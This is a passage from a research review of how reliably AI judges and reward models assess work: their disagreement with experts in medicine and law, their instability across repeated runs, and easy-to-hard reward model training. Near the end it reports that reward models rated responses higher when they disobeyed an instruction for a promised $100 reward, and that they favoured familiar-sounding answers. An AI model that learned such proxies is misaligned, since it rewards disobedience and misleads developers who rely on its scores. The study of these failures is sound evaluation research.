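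The judges also differed much more on the ambiguous items than they did overall. Across all prompts, GPT-OSS-120B was right 97.9% of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash 94.1%, but on the ambiguous items they scored 81% and 34%. Nearly all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's mistakes on those items were wrong answers that it accepted, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that it may favour answers from a related model. The longest prompt raised average accuracy on the ambiguous items to 66.3% but lowered it on the nearly agreed ones to 93.6%, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

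Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers defined the groups. If fewer than 90% of the designs agree on an item, more than 10% of them must be wrong, whichever verdict is correct. Accuracy on the ambiguous items therefore had to be below 90% across the 60 designs, though it could have been far higher than the actual 64.4%. "Ambiguous" here means that the judges disagreed, and people may have found some of these items easy.

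The definition also counts every unanimous verdict as correct. In *CulturalRiddles*, the two judges shared about two thirds of their errors, and together they accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected. If judges also shared errors on the exam questions, their true accuracy was below 96.6%, although such errors should have been rarer there because the judges had the verified answer.

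The riddles also show that an item can be easy for people and hard for AI. Individual AI judges rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, but only about 5% of answers labelled simply correct. Some of the ambiguous exam answers may have been hard to judge for a similar reason, since a judge given the verified answer still has to decide whether a differently worded answer means the same thing.

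### Repeating the same verdict

A developer can look for uncertain items without human labels by running the same judge several times. In an early study, *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) had three small models choose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times per question. They measured stability with McDonald's omega, which estimates how much of the variation in repeated measurements reflects a common underlying value, with 1 meaning perfect stability.

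Some questions came from SQuAD, which tests understanding of a short passage, and others from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Usually all five answers to a SQuAD question were right, and all five to a BIG-Bench Hard question were wrong. Yet whenever the researchers allowed any randomness in the output, all three judges gave less stable verdicts on SQuAD than on BIG-Bench Hard, with omega, the measure of stability, lower by 0.03 to 0.13. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of choosing between several good answers.

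The result also shows why stability is a poor measure of accuracy, since on at least half of the BIG-Bench Hard questions a judge had no correct answer to choose. The exact omega values are not very informative, because omega is designed for numerical scores and these verdicts were letters.

Removing the randomness gave an omega of 1, but Schroeder and Wood-Doughty warn that this only repeats one possible verdict. Newer judges may give different verdicts even with the randomness setting at zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, at that setting. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 prompts. On the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. The same model won overall in every run, so a developer who looked only at the final result would have missed the instability.

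Verdicts that change when a model repeats a task tend to be close calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a scoring model that gives the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five passes through the RiceChem dataset, about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once. Each of those verdicts had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6, so one could have used the probabilities alone to flag the verdicts that might change.

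Repeated voting makes such verdicts more consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that, on average, 11 votes were needed for the majority verdict to match the result of 50 votes with 95% probability. But the majority verdict is only the one the judge usually gives, and it may be wrong.

Running one judge several times can also miss the items on which different judges disagree. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), which also used SummEval, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 gave stable ratings of consistency and very unstable ratings of fluency. Cong and colleagues found that consistency was the hardest aspect for their panel of judges. The two studies used different models, but their results are compatible, since each judge may give a summary the same rating every time while another judge gives it a different one.

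### Predicting reliability from the text

Features of the text could also show where a judge is likely to fail, before anyone has rated the item. Cong and colleagues trained a simple model to find cases that were easy for people and hard for AI, using the words and lengths of the summary and article, among other features. Given one such case and one other case, the model told them apart correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its score on a measure of precision fell from 0.34 to 0.29 on articles absent from its training data, compared with about 0.23 for guessing.

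Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, used such predictions to choose judges. Their system, Jury-on-Demand, works as follows:

1. It measures features of the text, such as its length, readability and topic.
2. For each of ten judges, a trained predictor estimates the chance that the judge's score will be close to a human expert's.
3. The system selects the judges with the best predictions and averages their scores, giving more weight to those it expects to be more reliable.

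The measure of success was Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, between the system's scores and human scores. When the task was to rate whether the supplied documents supported the claims in an answer, Jury-on-Demand reached 0.68, compared with 0.58 for a plain average of all ten judges and 0.63 for the best single judge.

The judges studied did worse on longer answers, so length helped predict where they would do poorly. Human raters gave long answers the middle score more often, while most short answers were either fully supported or badly unsupported. Length was therefore useful partly because long answers were more often borderline, and it may be less useful on tasks where they are not.

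To see whether the predictions carried over, Li and colleagues left one data source out of training at a time and tested the system on it:

| Quality rated | Source left out | Jury-on-Demand | Fixed jury | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of answers | ALCE | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Relevance of answers | HotpotQA | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Relevance of answers | MS MARCO | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
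| Factual support for summaries | DialSummEval | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Factual support for summaries | SummEval | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Factual support for summaries | TL;DR | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Factual support for summaries | UniSumEval | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Jury-on-Demand beat the fixed jury on six of the seven sources, but did worse on SummEval. It also beat the best single judge on six, though only by 0.01 to 0.03. That comparison favours the single judge, because a developer would not know in advance which judge would be best on a new source. The researchers describe the result as partial generalisation.

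Every source left out still involved a task on which the predictors had trained. Neither Li and colleagues nor Cong and colleagues trained predictors on one kind of task, such as summarising, and tested them on another, such as medical advice. Jury-on-Demand also needs separate predictors for each task and each quality rated, so a developer would have to collect human scores for a new task before using it there.

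## Comparisons with experts in medicine, law, research and other fields

For medical or legal work, the human scores that Jury-on-Demand needs must come from people qualified in the field. Researchers have compared AI judges with such experts in medicine, law, nutrition and several other fields. AI judges tend to agree with experts less on open-ended work than on structured work, but experts also agree less with each other there. Some results do not fit this pattern.

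### From sorting tweets to twenty kinds of task

Early evidence for AI labels came from simple tasks. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, had ChatGPT sort tweets and news articles by features such as topic and stance. Measured against trained annotators' labels, ChatGPT's accuracy was on average about 25 percentage points higher than crowdworkers'. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023), in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, tested GPT-4 on 27 labelling tasks from published social science and reported promising results that depended heavily on the dataset and the kind of label.

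Bavaresco and colleagues found even wider variation when they looked beyond labelling. Their 20 datasets contain more than 70,000 items, including translations, recipes, conversations and mathematical reasoning. They gave 11 models the human raters' instructions, where available, and compared the models' answers with the raters'. The table shows some of GPT-4o's results. The last column shows how closely a single rater matched the combined verdict of all the raters.

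| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | Single rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Chat about set topics (Topical Chat) | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Generated recipes | Rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | Rank correlation | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| English–German translation, 2020 | Rank correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |

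Bavaresco and colleagues conclude that task difficulty, measured by human agreement, does not fully account for the variation in GPT-4o's performance. GPT-4o did worst on chatbot safety, where a single rater matched the others least, but it also fell far short of a single rater on Topical Chat, where people agreed fairly well. It nearly equalled a single rater on both kinds of summary.

The paper calls the last column an upper bound, but GPT-4o exceeded it on recipes. This is possible because a judge can match a group's combined verdict more closely than a typical member does.

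Some of the lowest scores are poor evidence of how well the models judge. GPT-4o's kappa on a medical safety dataset was 0.01, but many of the models responded to medical questions with an explanation instead of a label, and safety training made some refuse to answer. The researchers replaced each unusable response with a random label. If a judge answers only half the items, random labels on the other half will roughly halve its kappa. However, random labels cannot explain GPT-4o's kappa of −0.24 on DICES-990, where its labels must have disagreed with the raters' more often than chance would predict.

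Results varied between datasets even on the same task. GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings of English–German translations was 0.63 on the 2020 data and 0.22 on the 2023 data. One possible reason is that translation systems had improved, leaving smaller differences to judge, as happened with Reddit summaries. All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. The variation is the more useful finding, because a developer who had tested GPT-4o on recipes would have learned almost nothing about how it would do on chatbot safety.

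### Agreement in healthcare

Medicine has the largest collection of expert comparisons. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 studies that used AI judges on medical work. Reported agreement was 0.82–0.93 on structured documentation (such as checking whether a clinical note is complete), 0.64–0.79 on semi-structured assessments, and 0.47–0.71 on complex reasoning (such as diagnosis).

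These ranges combine results that are not comparable, so they are not direct evidence that judges get worse as tasks get harder. The studies used different models, prompts and raters, and they measured agreement in different ways. The choice of measure alone can move a study from one range to another. For example, the healthcare study with a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data would be just above the semi-structured range by raw agreement and in the middle of the complex range by kappa.

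The review also contradicts itself about the ranges. One passage describes the 0.82–0.93 range as intraclass correlations, but another gives 0.87 as the highest intraclass correlation in any of the studies, so the 0.93 must be some other statistic. The 0.87 came from a system the reviewers recommend as a model for complex clinical tasks, yet it is well above their range for complex reasoning. Elsewhere they give a range of 0.47–0.90 for diagnostic reasoning, which overlaps with the range for structured documentation.

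Thirteen of the review's 49 studies involved no human experts, and the median number in the other 36 was three. With so few raters, one unusually strict doctor can noticeably change the result. The review therefore supports the modest conclusion that agreement on medical reasoning varies widely and is sometimes low. It does not measure how much a particular judge's agreement with experts falls between clinical notes and diagnosis.

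### When clinicians disagree with each other

Low agreement on complex tasks may also come from the clinicians. Li and colleagues make this point with two large benchmarks, HealthBench and MedHELM. HealthBench tests replies to health questions and involved 262 physicians. MedHELM covers many kinds of medical task and involved 49 clinicians from 14 specialties.

| Benchmark | Measure | Judge and clinicians | Clinicians with each other |
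|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Macro F1 | 0.572–0.706 | 0.569–0.730 |
| MedHELM | Intraclass correlation | 0.47 | 0.43 |

F1 combines the share of a rater's "yes" verdicts that match the reference with the share of the reference's "yes" verdicts that the rater finds. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". A rater who guessed, but said "yes" as often as the reference did, would have a macro F1 of about 0.5. At the low end of the HealthBench range, physicians were therefore only slightly better than guesswork at predicting each other's verdicts, and so was the judge at predicting the physicians' verdicts.

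On both benchmarks, the judge agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other. The MedHELM comparison slightly favours the AI because its score came from a jury of models, and combined verdicts vary less at random than individual ones. Still, these results show that an agreement of 0.47 is not, on its own, proof that the judge failed.

Rates of agreement with experts are weak evidence that an AI judge was right. Suppose clinicians assess 100 replies and are unanimous on 60 and evenly split on the other 40. Two clinicians chosen at random will agree on all of the 60 and, on average, half of the 40, which makes 80%. A judge that matches them on the 60 will also agree with a random clinician 80% of the time, whether it gets every disputed reply right, gets every one wrong or guesses, because half the clinicians will disagree with any verdict it gives on those replies.

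Disagreement among clinicians thus puts a ceiling on what an agreement score can show. Once a judge reaches that ceiling, more agreement data of the same kind cannot show whether it is better or worse than the clinicians on the cases they dispute. Those are often the cases where a second opinion would be most valuable.

Even unanimous clinicians can be wrong. If they follow a guideline that new research has overturned, an AI judge that learned the same guideline will agree with them, while a better-informed judge will not. Li and colleagues found that none of the 49 studies had tested whether a judge stayed reliable over time, for instance after guidelines changed.

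Equal agreement rates can also hide differences in how serious the errors are. Two physicians might disagree about a fifth of the replies because one prefers a warmer tone, while an AI judge might disagree with both of them about a fifth because it misses dangerous doses. Only the judge's disagreements would put patients at risk. The reviewers found no study that tested whether a judge could distinguish minor errors from life-threatening ones.

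### Dietitians, psychologists and ordinary users

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared GPT-4's judgments with those of experts and members of the public. They wrote 25 requests for advice on diet and 25 on mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer each one. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each request in their own field and explained their choices. GPT-4 did the same, both with an ordinary prompt and with one that told it to act as an expert in the field. Later, ten members of the public judged the answers in each field.

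| Raters compared | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and experts, ordinary prompt | 64% | 60% |
| Judge and experts, expert prompt | 68% | 64% |
| Judge and the public, ordinary prompt | 80% | 80% |
| Judge and the public, expert prompt | 76% | 76% |

Chance agreement would be 50%, so under the ordinary prompt the judge's agreement with psychologists was less than halfway from chance to the experts' agreement with each other. Expert disagreement cannot explain the whole shortfall here, as it could on HealthBench and MedHELM. The judge agreed with experts 11 or 12 points less often than the experts agreed with each other, or 7 or 8 points less often with the expert prompt.

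Given the 80% agreement, a developer who checked GPT-4 only against ordinary users would have found it fairly reliable on both subjects and had no reason to suspect that specialists disagreed with it far more often. Bavaresco and colleagues also found that AI judges agreed more with ordinary people than with specialists on rating scales. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that this happens because developers trained the models mostly on ordinary people's preferences, but they did not test this explanation. Ordinary users and AI judges may instead both respond to features that are easy to see, such as length and detail.

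The study is small, however. All eight figures for the judge are multiples of 4%, as they would be if each came from 25 verdicts. In that case, the expert prompt changed the result on one request in each field, which is no evidence that it helps. The researchers report a highly significant difference between experts and the public (p < 0.0001). But a difference between 64% and 80% on 25 requests could easily arise by chance, so they presumably counted each rater's answers separately. Ten people's answers to the same request are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger than that test suggests.

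The results on particular qualities are even less certain. Telling the judge to act as a psychologist cut its agreement with psychologists about clarity from 70% to 40%. But each request came with only two such questions, spread over five qualities, so each percentage is based on about ten verdicts, and a drop of 30 points may mean that three verdicts changed.

The experts' written reasons describe problems of a kind that the AI judge often overlooked. One dietitian rejected an answer because it did not stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told the reader what condition they probably had, based on a few vague symptoms. The judge instead often praised answers for following the request or giving more detail.

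The experts and the AI judge meant different things by clarity. The judge tended to treat a fuller answer as clearer, while psychologists often preferred a shorter one. One psychologist pointed out that a long list of symptoms might alarm a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A longer answer may contain more correct statements and still be worse advice for the person who asked, and a judge trained to spot factual errors might not notice this.

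### A judge that passed every failed exam

A Polish experiment found a much larger gap. The National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts in Poland, and lawyers who want to join it must draft a judgment in a mock case. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three AI systems take the 2025 exam. The official examining committee marked the three judgments out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and had it mark the same judgments.

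| Part of the mark | Maximum | GPT-4.1: committee | GPT-4.1: judge | Claude 4 Sonnet: committee | Claude 4 Sonnet: judge | Bielik 2.6: committee | Bielik 2.6: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment | 20 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 18 | 1 | 15 |
| Use of legal provisions | 30 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5 | 27 | 8 | 27 | 4 | 25 |
| Logic | 10 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
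| Language and style | 10 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 37 | 88 | 30 | 90 | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed all three judgments written by the AI candidates and said that basic errors would have disqualified them whatever their score. GPT-4o's scores would have comfortably passed all three. Its scores were closest to the committee's on language and furthest from them on the law, where GPT-4o gave each judgment 28 of 30 points and the committee gave each zero. The judgments had cited articles that did not exist or applied real ones to the wrong point.

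Good writing may have hidden these faults. GPT-4.1's judgment looked much like a professional document, and committee members admitted that they too had found it convincing until they read it closely. GPT-4o apparently relied on its first impression, even though its prompt contained an analysis it could have checked each citation against.

A correct reference helped AI judges much more on Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions than on Mahdavi and colleagues' proofs. A legal judgment resembles a proof because it can reach the right conclusion for bad reasons, and an AI judge has to check whether each provision supports the point it is cited for.

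GPT-4o had no general difficulty with Polish legal texts. In a separate test, Karp and colleagues used it to extract formal details from 101 case descriptions, such as when an appeal was filed and what fee the appellant should have paid, and it was right about 97% of the time. Yet the same model could give a high mark to a judgment that deserved to fail. A developer who tested it only on the formal details would have trusted its legal assessments too much.

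Three judgments in one exam are too few to show how often this happens. The researchers used one judge and one prompt, and GPT-4o was already an older model. The committee probably also knew that AI systems had written the answers, which could have made it stricter. Its reported comments are not entirely consistent. It criticised Claude for naming one adjudicator when the case needed three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the same case needed one. But the gap of 51 to 77 points is far too large for such a mistake to explain.

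### Appellate judgments and the limits of correlation

A newer study of legal writing seems to contradict the Polish result. For *AppellateGen*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,351 Chinese court cases in which a higher court had reviewed the first judgment. AI systems had to write the higher court's judgment from the first judgment and any new facts. DeepSeek-V3.2 then scored each attempt from 0 to 5 on its verdict, facts, use of law and reasoning. Four legal experts scored a random sample of 50 cases. The researchers report strong correlations between the experts' scores and DeepSeek-V3.2's on all four qualities.

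The documents are long and technical, averaging more than 5,000 Chinese characters. Strong correlations would be surprising here if judges simply got worse as the work became more specialised. DeepSeek's scores were also low, with even the best system averaging only about 2.5 out of 5.

One reason may be that part of the task was checkable. The AI judge knew how the real court had ruled, and the scoring rules gave 0 for the verdict whenever an AI-written judgment upheld a decision that the court had reversed, or reversed one that it had upheld. Both people and AI can apply that rule without assessing legal quality. If the judge and an expert both gave 0 to the same 40% of judgments for this reason, and each scored the rest at random from 1 to 5, their scores would still have a correlation of about 0.64. The rule does not apply to the scores for facts, law and reasoning, so strong correlations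 on those are better evidence that the judge recognised good legal work.

Correlation also ignores how lenient a judge is. It measures whether the judge gives higher scores to the items that experts score higher, and a judge can do this while passing everything. In an extreme example, the Polish exam, GPT-4o passed three judgments that the committee failed, yet the correlation between the committee's totals (37, 30 and 8) and GPT-4o's (88, 90 and 85) is 0.80. Three judgments are too few for that figure to mean much by itself.

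The two legal studies may therefore agree more than they seem to. An AI judge whose scores correlate well with experts' scores may be good enough to compare two legal writing systems. Deciding whether a particular judgment is sound enough to use requires scores that are neither too high nor too low, as well as scores that rank the judgments correctly. Yang and colleagues' correlations do not establish that the scores are at the right level.

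### Judges that agree with each other

AI judges can also agree poorly with experts on short texts in everyday language. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, studied 1,400 human-written replies that challenge hateful posts. Specialists in the field had rated the replies for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability. Twelve open models rated the same replies and also chose the better of two replies.

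The highest kappas between a model and the experts came from Qwen 2.5 72B's judgments of coherence. They were 0.19 for ratings, with partial credit for near misses, and 0.25 for choices between two replies to the same post. The model's rank correlation with the experts was higher, at 0.42, so it was better at ranking the replies than at matching the experts' scores.

Leniency may account for some of this difference. The experts gave 95% of the replies a 1 or 2 out of 5 for coherence. A judge that used the whole scale could rank the replies sensibly and still rarely match the experts' scores. And with so many replies on the same two scores, even a good judge would have had few differences in quality to detect.

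Ties may explain part of the low agreement on direct choices. The experts had never compared replies side by side, so Alali and colleagues worked out the "correct" choice from the experts' ratings and recorded a tie when two replies had the same score. Half the pairs were ties. A judge that never called a tie could match at most half of the labels, and its kappa could reach only about 0.33 even if it picked the better reply in every pair that wasn't a tie. A kappa of 0.25 is fairly close to that limit, so it could come from a judge that picks the better reply quite often but rarely calls a tie.

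Another result fits this explanation. The researchers had the models score the two replies separately, then compared the scores as they had compared the experts'. This raised Qwen's kappa for coherence from 0.25 to 0.35, and Mixtral 8×7B's from 0.07 to 0.34. Separate scores on a five-point scale produce more ties than asking which of two replies is better.

The models agreed with each other much more than they agreed with the experts. On coherence, the kappa between OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B was 0.76, while neither exceeded 0.21 with the experts in the same setting. The models' shared tendency to avoid ties could account for some of that difference. Whatever the cause, their agreement would have given a developer little reason to trust either model's verdict in place of an expert's.

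Shared errors also limit what a panel of judges can achieve. If three judges each make the wrong decision with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If three judges each err 15% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong about 6% of the time. Li and colleagues, in their healthcare review, estimate that this would rise to 11.4% if the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.6, which would remove most of the benefit of the extra judges. They assumed this correlation for judges from the same model family and did not measure it on medical work. Correlated errors matter here because 27 of the 49 healthcare studies used only GPT models as judges. If a GPT model also wrote the text, it may have had the same gaps in medical knowledge as its judges, which would then have been unlikely to notice the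 resulting mistakes.

The counterspeech results come from 12 fairly old models, none of which is a current frontier model. The models had to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, even when the prompt listed steps to think through. Newer judges may do better. However, the replies are short and written in everyday language, so length and technical language cannot explain why these models did badly.

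### Missing context, missing knowledge and real disagreement

Low agreement with experts can have several causes, and only some are faults in the judge. The simplest first check is whether the experts disagree with each other enough to explain the low score, as they did on MedHELM but not in the dietetics study.

An AI judge may lack information that an expert would have. A discharge summary can look complete and still be dangerous if it leaves out an urgent test result or conflicts with the patient's list of medicines. A judge that sees only the summary cannot detect either problem. Li and colleagues found no study that tested whether judges received and properly used this kind of patient information.

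This gap also affects the experts. If doctors rate the same isolated text as the judge, both may miss the danger and therefore agree. A high score would then measure agreement on an easier task than the one doctors perform with real patients. Malaviya and colleagues' method of supplying the missing details suggests a test in which researchers give the judge and the experts the patient's record and see whose verdicts change.

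A judge may also lack knowledge, which may be why GPT-4 overlooked the dangers of a diet. Adding the relevant guideline to the prompt would test this. If the judge's verdict then matches the expert's, it probably lacked the guideline or did not apply it without a reminder. Supplying knowledge is not always enough, since GPT-4o already had the correct legal analysis in the Polish exam and failed to use it.

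The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed over values, and more context or knowledge will not settle that kind of conflict. If researchers tested an AI judge against only one of those psychiatrists, its score would depend on which one they recruited.

Several of these causes can contribute to a single verdict. When GPT-4 preferred a detailed answer about mental health and a psychologist preferred a brief one, GPT-4 may have lacked information about who was asking or about how long lists of symptoms can alarm some readers. It may also have given completeness more weight than reassurance, as some psychologists would. The explanations that AI judges write cannot be used to tell which causes applied, because a judge asked to justify its choice may give a plausible reason that had little influence on that choice.

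### Exceptions to a simple decline

In several of these comparisons, agreement with people did not fall steadily as tasks became harder. GPT-4o agreed with people more on recipes than on casual conversation, which people can judge without special training. Open models agreed little with experts on brief replies to hateful posts, while DeepSeek-V3.2 reportedly agreed well with them on long appellate judgments. On HealthBench and MedHELM, AI judges agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other, even on complex medical work.

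A task's field is also a poor guide to how well AI judges will do on it. Law produced both one of the most favourable results and the least favourable one. GPT-4o's two contrasting results in the Polish project suggest that the kind of question matters more. An AI judge can answer "When did the appellant file the appeal?" by finding a date, but it has to understand both the provision and the argument to answer "Does this provision support the argument?"

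All these comparisons are less certain because the judges differ, so a better result may come from a newer or stronger judge rather than an easier task. The studies also report results as percentages, kappas, correlations and marks out of 100, which cannot be placed on one scale. A fair test of whether reliability declines on harder tasks would have the same current judge assess easy and hard work in one field, with several experts assessing both and a single measure of agreement.

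## Training a judge on easy tasks and using it on hard ones

Experts are scarce and sometimes disagree, so developers would like a judge for hard work that they can train without experts' labels on that work. One proposal is to train it only on work that people can assess well:

1. People label easy work, such as solutions to simple mathematics problems.
2. Developers train a reward model on those labels.
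3. The reward model scores harder work that nobody has labelled.
4. Developers use the scores to choose among answers to hard questions, or to train another model.

The proposal depends on easy-to-hard generalisation, where a model trained on easy examples also does well on hard ones. This could happen because a large language model has already been trained on a lot of text about hard subjects. The labels may then only need to show it what people want from a judge, and easy examples may do that just as well as hard ones.

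The main risk is that the labels on easy tasks can fit more than one rule. For example, the correct answer to an easy question is often the most familiar-sounding one. A reward model that learned to favour familiar-sounding answers would do well on easy tasks but might fail on hard ones, where there are no labels to check it against.

Researchers test the proposal on hard tasks that do have labels. They train on the easy part of a dataset and use the labels for the hard part only to check the result.

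### Selecting answers and training on harder mathematics

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the MATH competition problems, which are sorted into five levels, and treats levels 1–3 as easy and 4–5 as hard. Its main judges are process reward models, which score each step of a solution. It also tests outcome reward models, which predict whether the final answer is right.

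The researchers first used the reward model to help choose a final answer from many solutions that a model wrote to each problem. They compared weighted voting with majority voting, which picks the most common answer. Weighted voting adds up the reward model's scores for the solutions that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If three solutions reach 12 with scores of 0.2 each, and two reach 15 with scores of 0.7 each, majority voting picks 12 and weighted voting picks 15.

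Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and its advantage was larger on the hard problems. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of the whole test using a reward model to choose among 1,024 attempts per problem. Majority voting over 256 attempts solved at most 46.0%. Some of that difference may come from the extra attempts, but weighted voting also did better with equal numbers of attempts.

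The second use was reinforcement learning, where the results on hard problems were much weaker. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model before and after training with two algorithms: PPO, which rewards newly written answers, and DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. On hard problems, the only reward came from the reward model.

| Source of training solutions, and method | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
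|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| PRM800K, PPO on easy and hard problems | 45.4% | 14.9% | 29.4% |
| MetaMath, before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| MetaMath, PPO on easy and hard problems | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| MetaMath, DPO on easy problems only | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| MetaMath, DPO on easy and hard problems | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |

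Sun and colleagues emphasise that their best result, 34.0%, beat the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all five levels. But nearly all of the improvement was on easy problems. On hard problems, PPO raised accuracy by 2.7 points in one case and 1.1 in the other. These gains amount to about seven and three of the roughly 260 problems, and are small enough to be due to chance.

The two DPO rows test the proposal most cleanly, because they differ only in whether training included hard problems scored by the reward model. With those problems added, accuracy on hard problems fell from 16.0% to 10.7%, or about 14 fewer problems solved. One comparison of this size is not conclusive, but it doesn't support the idea that the reward model's scores on hard problems helped. The researchers also used some answers to hard problems, because they chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on a validation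 set that covered all five levels.

Selection again did better in a test on programming problems. For each harder problem, an outcome reward model trained only on introductory problems chose the program it scored highest out of 16. The larger model solved 3.3% of the interview-level problems with a single program each, and 10.7% when the reward model chose the program. Random choice would have solved about 3.3%, so some of what the reward model learned from introductory problems carried over to harder ones. On competition-level problems, the number solved rose from none to three out of 100.

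### Easy training data for models that answer questions

More of the research on easy-to-hard generalisation concerns models that answer questions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy or hard questions, or showed them a few examples in the prompt, and then tested them on hard ones. They measured the supervision gap recovered:

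SGR = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Each term in the SGR formula is a model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, hard data or no data. If a model scores 50% with no training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, the easy data gives 8 of the 10 points gained from hard data, so the SGR is 80%.

With Llama 2 70B, the SGR was usually between 70% and 100% on school science, college science, trivia and arithmetic word problems. One of the methods resembled judging because it scored each possible answer to a multiple-choice question and chose the one with the highest score. Hase and colleagues also found that easy data could be the better choice when hard data cost twice as much to label, or when hard data had twice as many errors and the error rates were high enough.

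The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, the SGR was 74% with examples from eighth-grade science and 57% with examples from third-grade science. The third-grade examples still provided more than half the benefit of college-level ones, but the decline is a reason not to assume that the method works however large the gap in difficulty is.

A later study, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), reported less favourable results. It sorted six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, trained seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Neither easy nor hard data improved results consistently across the whole range. Training helped most on neighbouring levels, and when the gap between levels was large enough, models sometimes did worse than with no training.

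Hase and colleagues measured difficulty mostly by human standards, such as school grade and number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues estimated it from the results of thousands of language models, using a simple form of the Rasch model, the method that Cong and colleagues applied to ratings of summaries. The two kinds of measure often disagreed. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for AI at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. Questions that are hard for people may therefore be only slightly harder for a model, which would make easy-to-hard generalisation look better than it is.

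This mismatch also affects the proposal, because people would choose training examples that they can label reliably, and those may not be easy for a model.

The amount of training data may matter too. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, a theoretical and experimental paper from 2026, splits the error on a test into two parts. One part is roughly proportional to

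√(D / n)

where D measures how far training has to move the model from its starting point, and n is the number of training examples. With four times as many examples, this part halves. The other part comes from the difference between the training and test data, and more examples of the same kind do not reduce it. Easy data keeps D small, so it works well when examples are few, but with plenty of data the second part dominates and harder examples become better. Hase and colleagues trained on at most 320 examples, which is where this theory would predict easy data to do well.

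### What a reward model learns from easy examples

A reward model can pass a test on harder tasks without having learned to judge quality. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* by training reward models on one dataset and testing them on another, across 69 pairs of datasets. The models had to choose which of two responses followed an instruction better, so guessing would be right half the time.

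Some results were encouraging. A reward model built on LLaMA 30B and trained on easy visual-pattern puzzles scored 75% on much harder ones. The paper describes this figure as accuracy in one place and, in another, as accuracy divided by the best the model could reach when trained on the hard puzzles. The two should be close, because that best accuracy was near 100% on most datasets. A model trained to judge Python programs was right on 84% of questions about US history.

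Clymer and colleagues then designed tests in which following the instruction conflicted with other features of a good response. In one, the instruction forbade something but mentioned a $100 reward for doing it anyway, and the reward model tended to rate the response that disobeyed higher. It also gave higher ratings to accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and to answers that repeated common human misconceptions.

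The reward model's choices often matched a much simpler rule of picking the response that was more predictable to the original language model. It agreed with this rule on 70% of test items but was correct on only 66%. The researchers could not establish why it matched the rule so often. If the reward model had learned the rule from its training data, it should have followed the rule more closely when the rule worked well on that data, but this link was weak.

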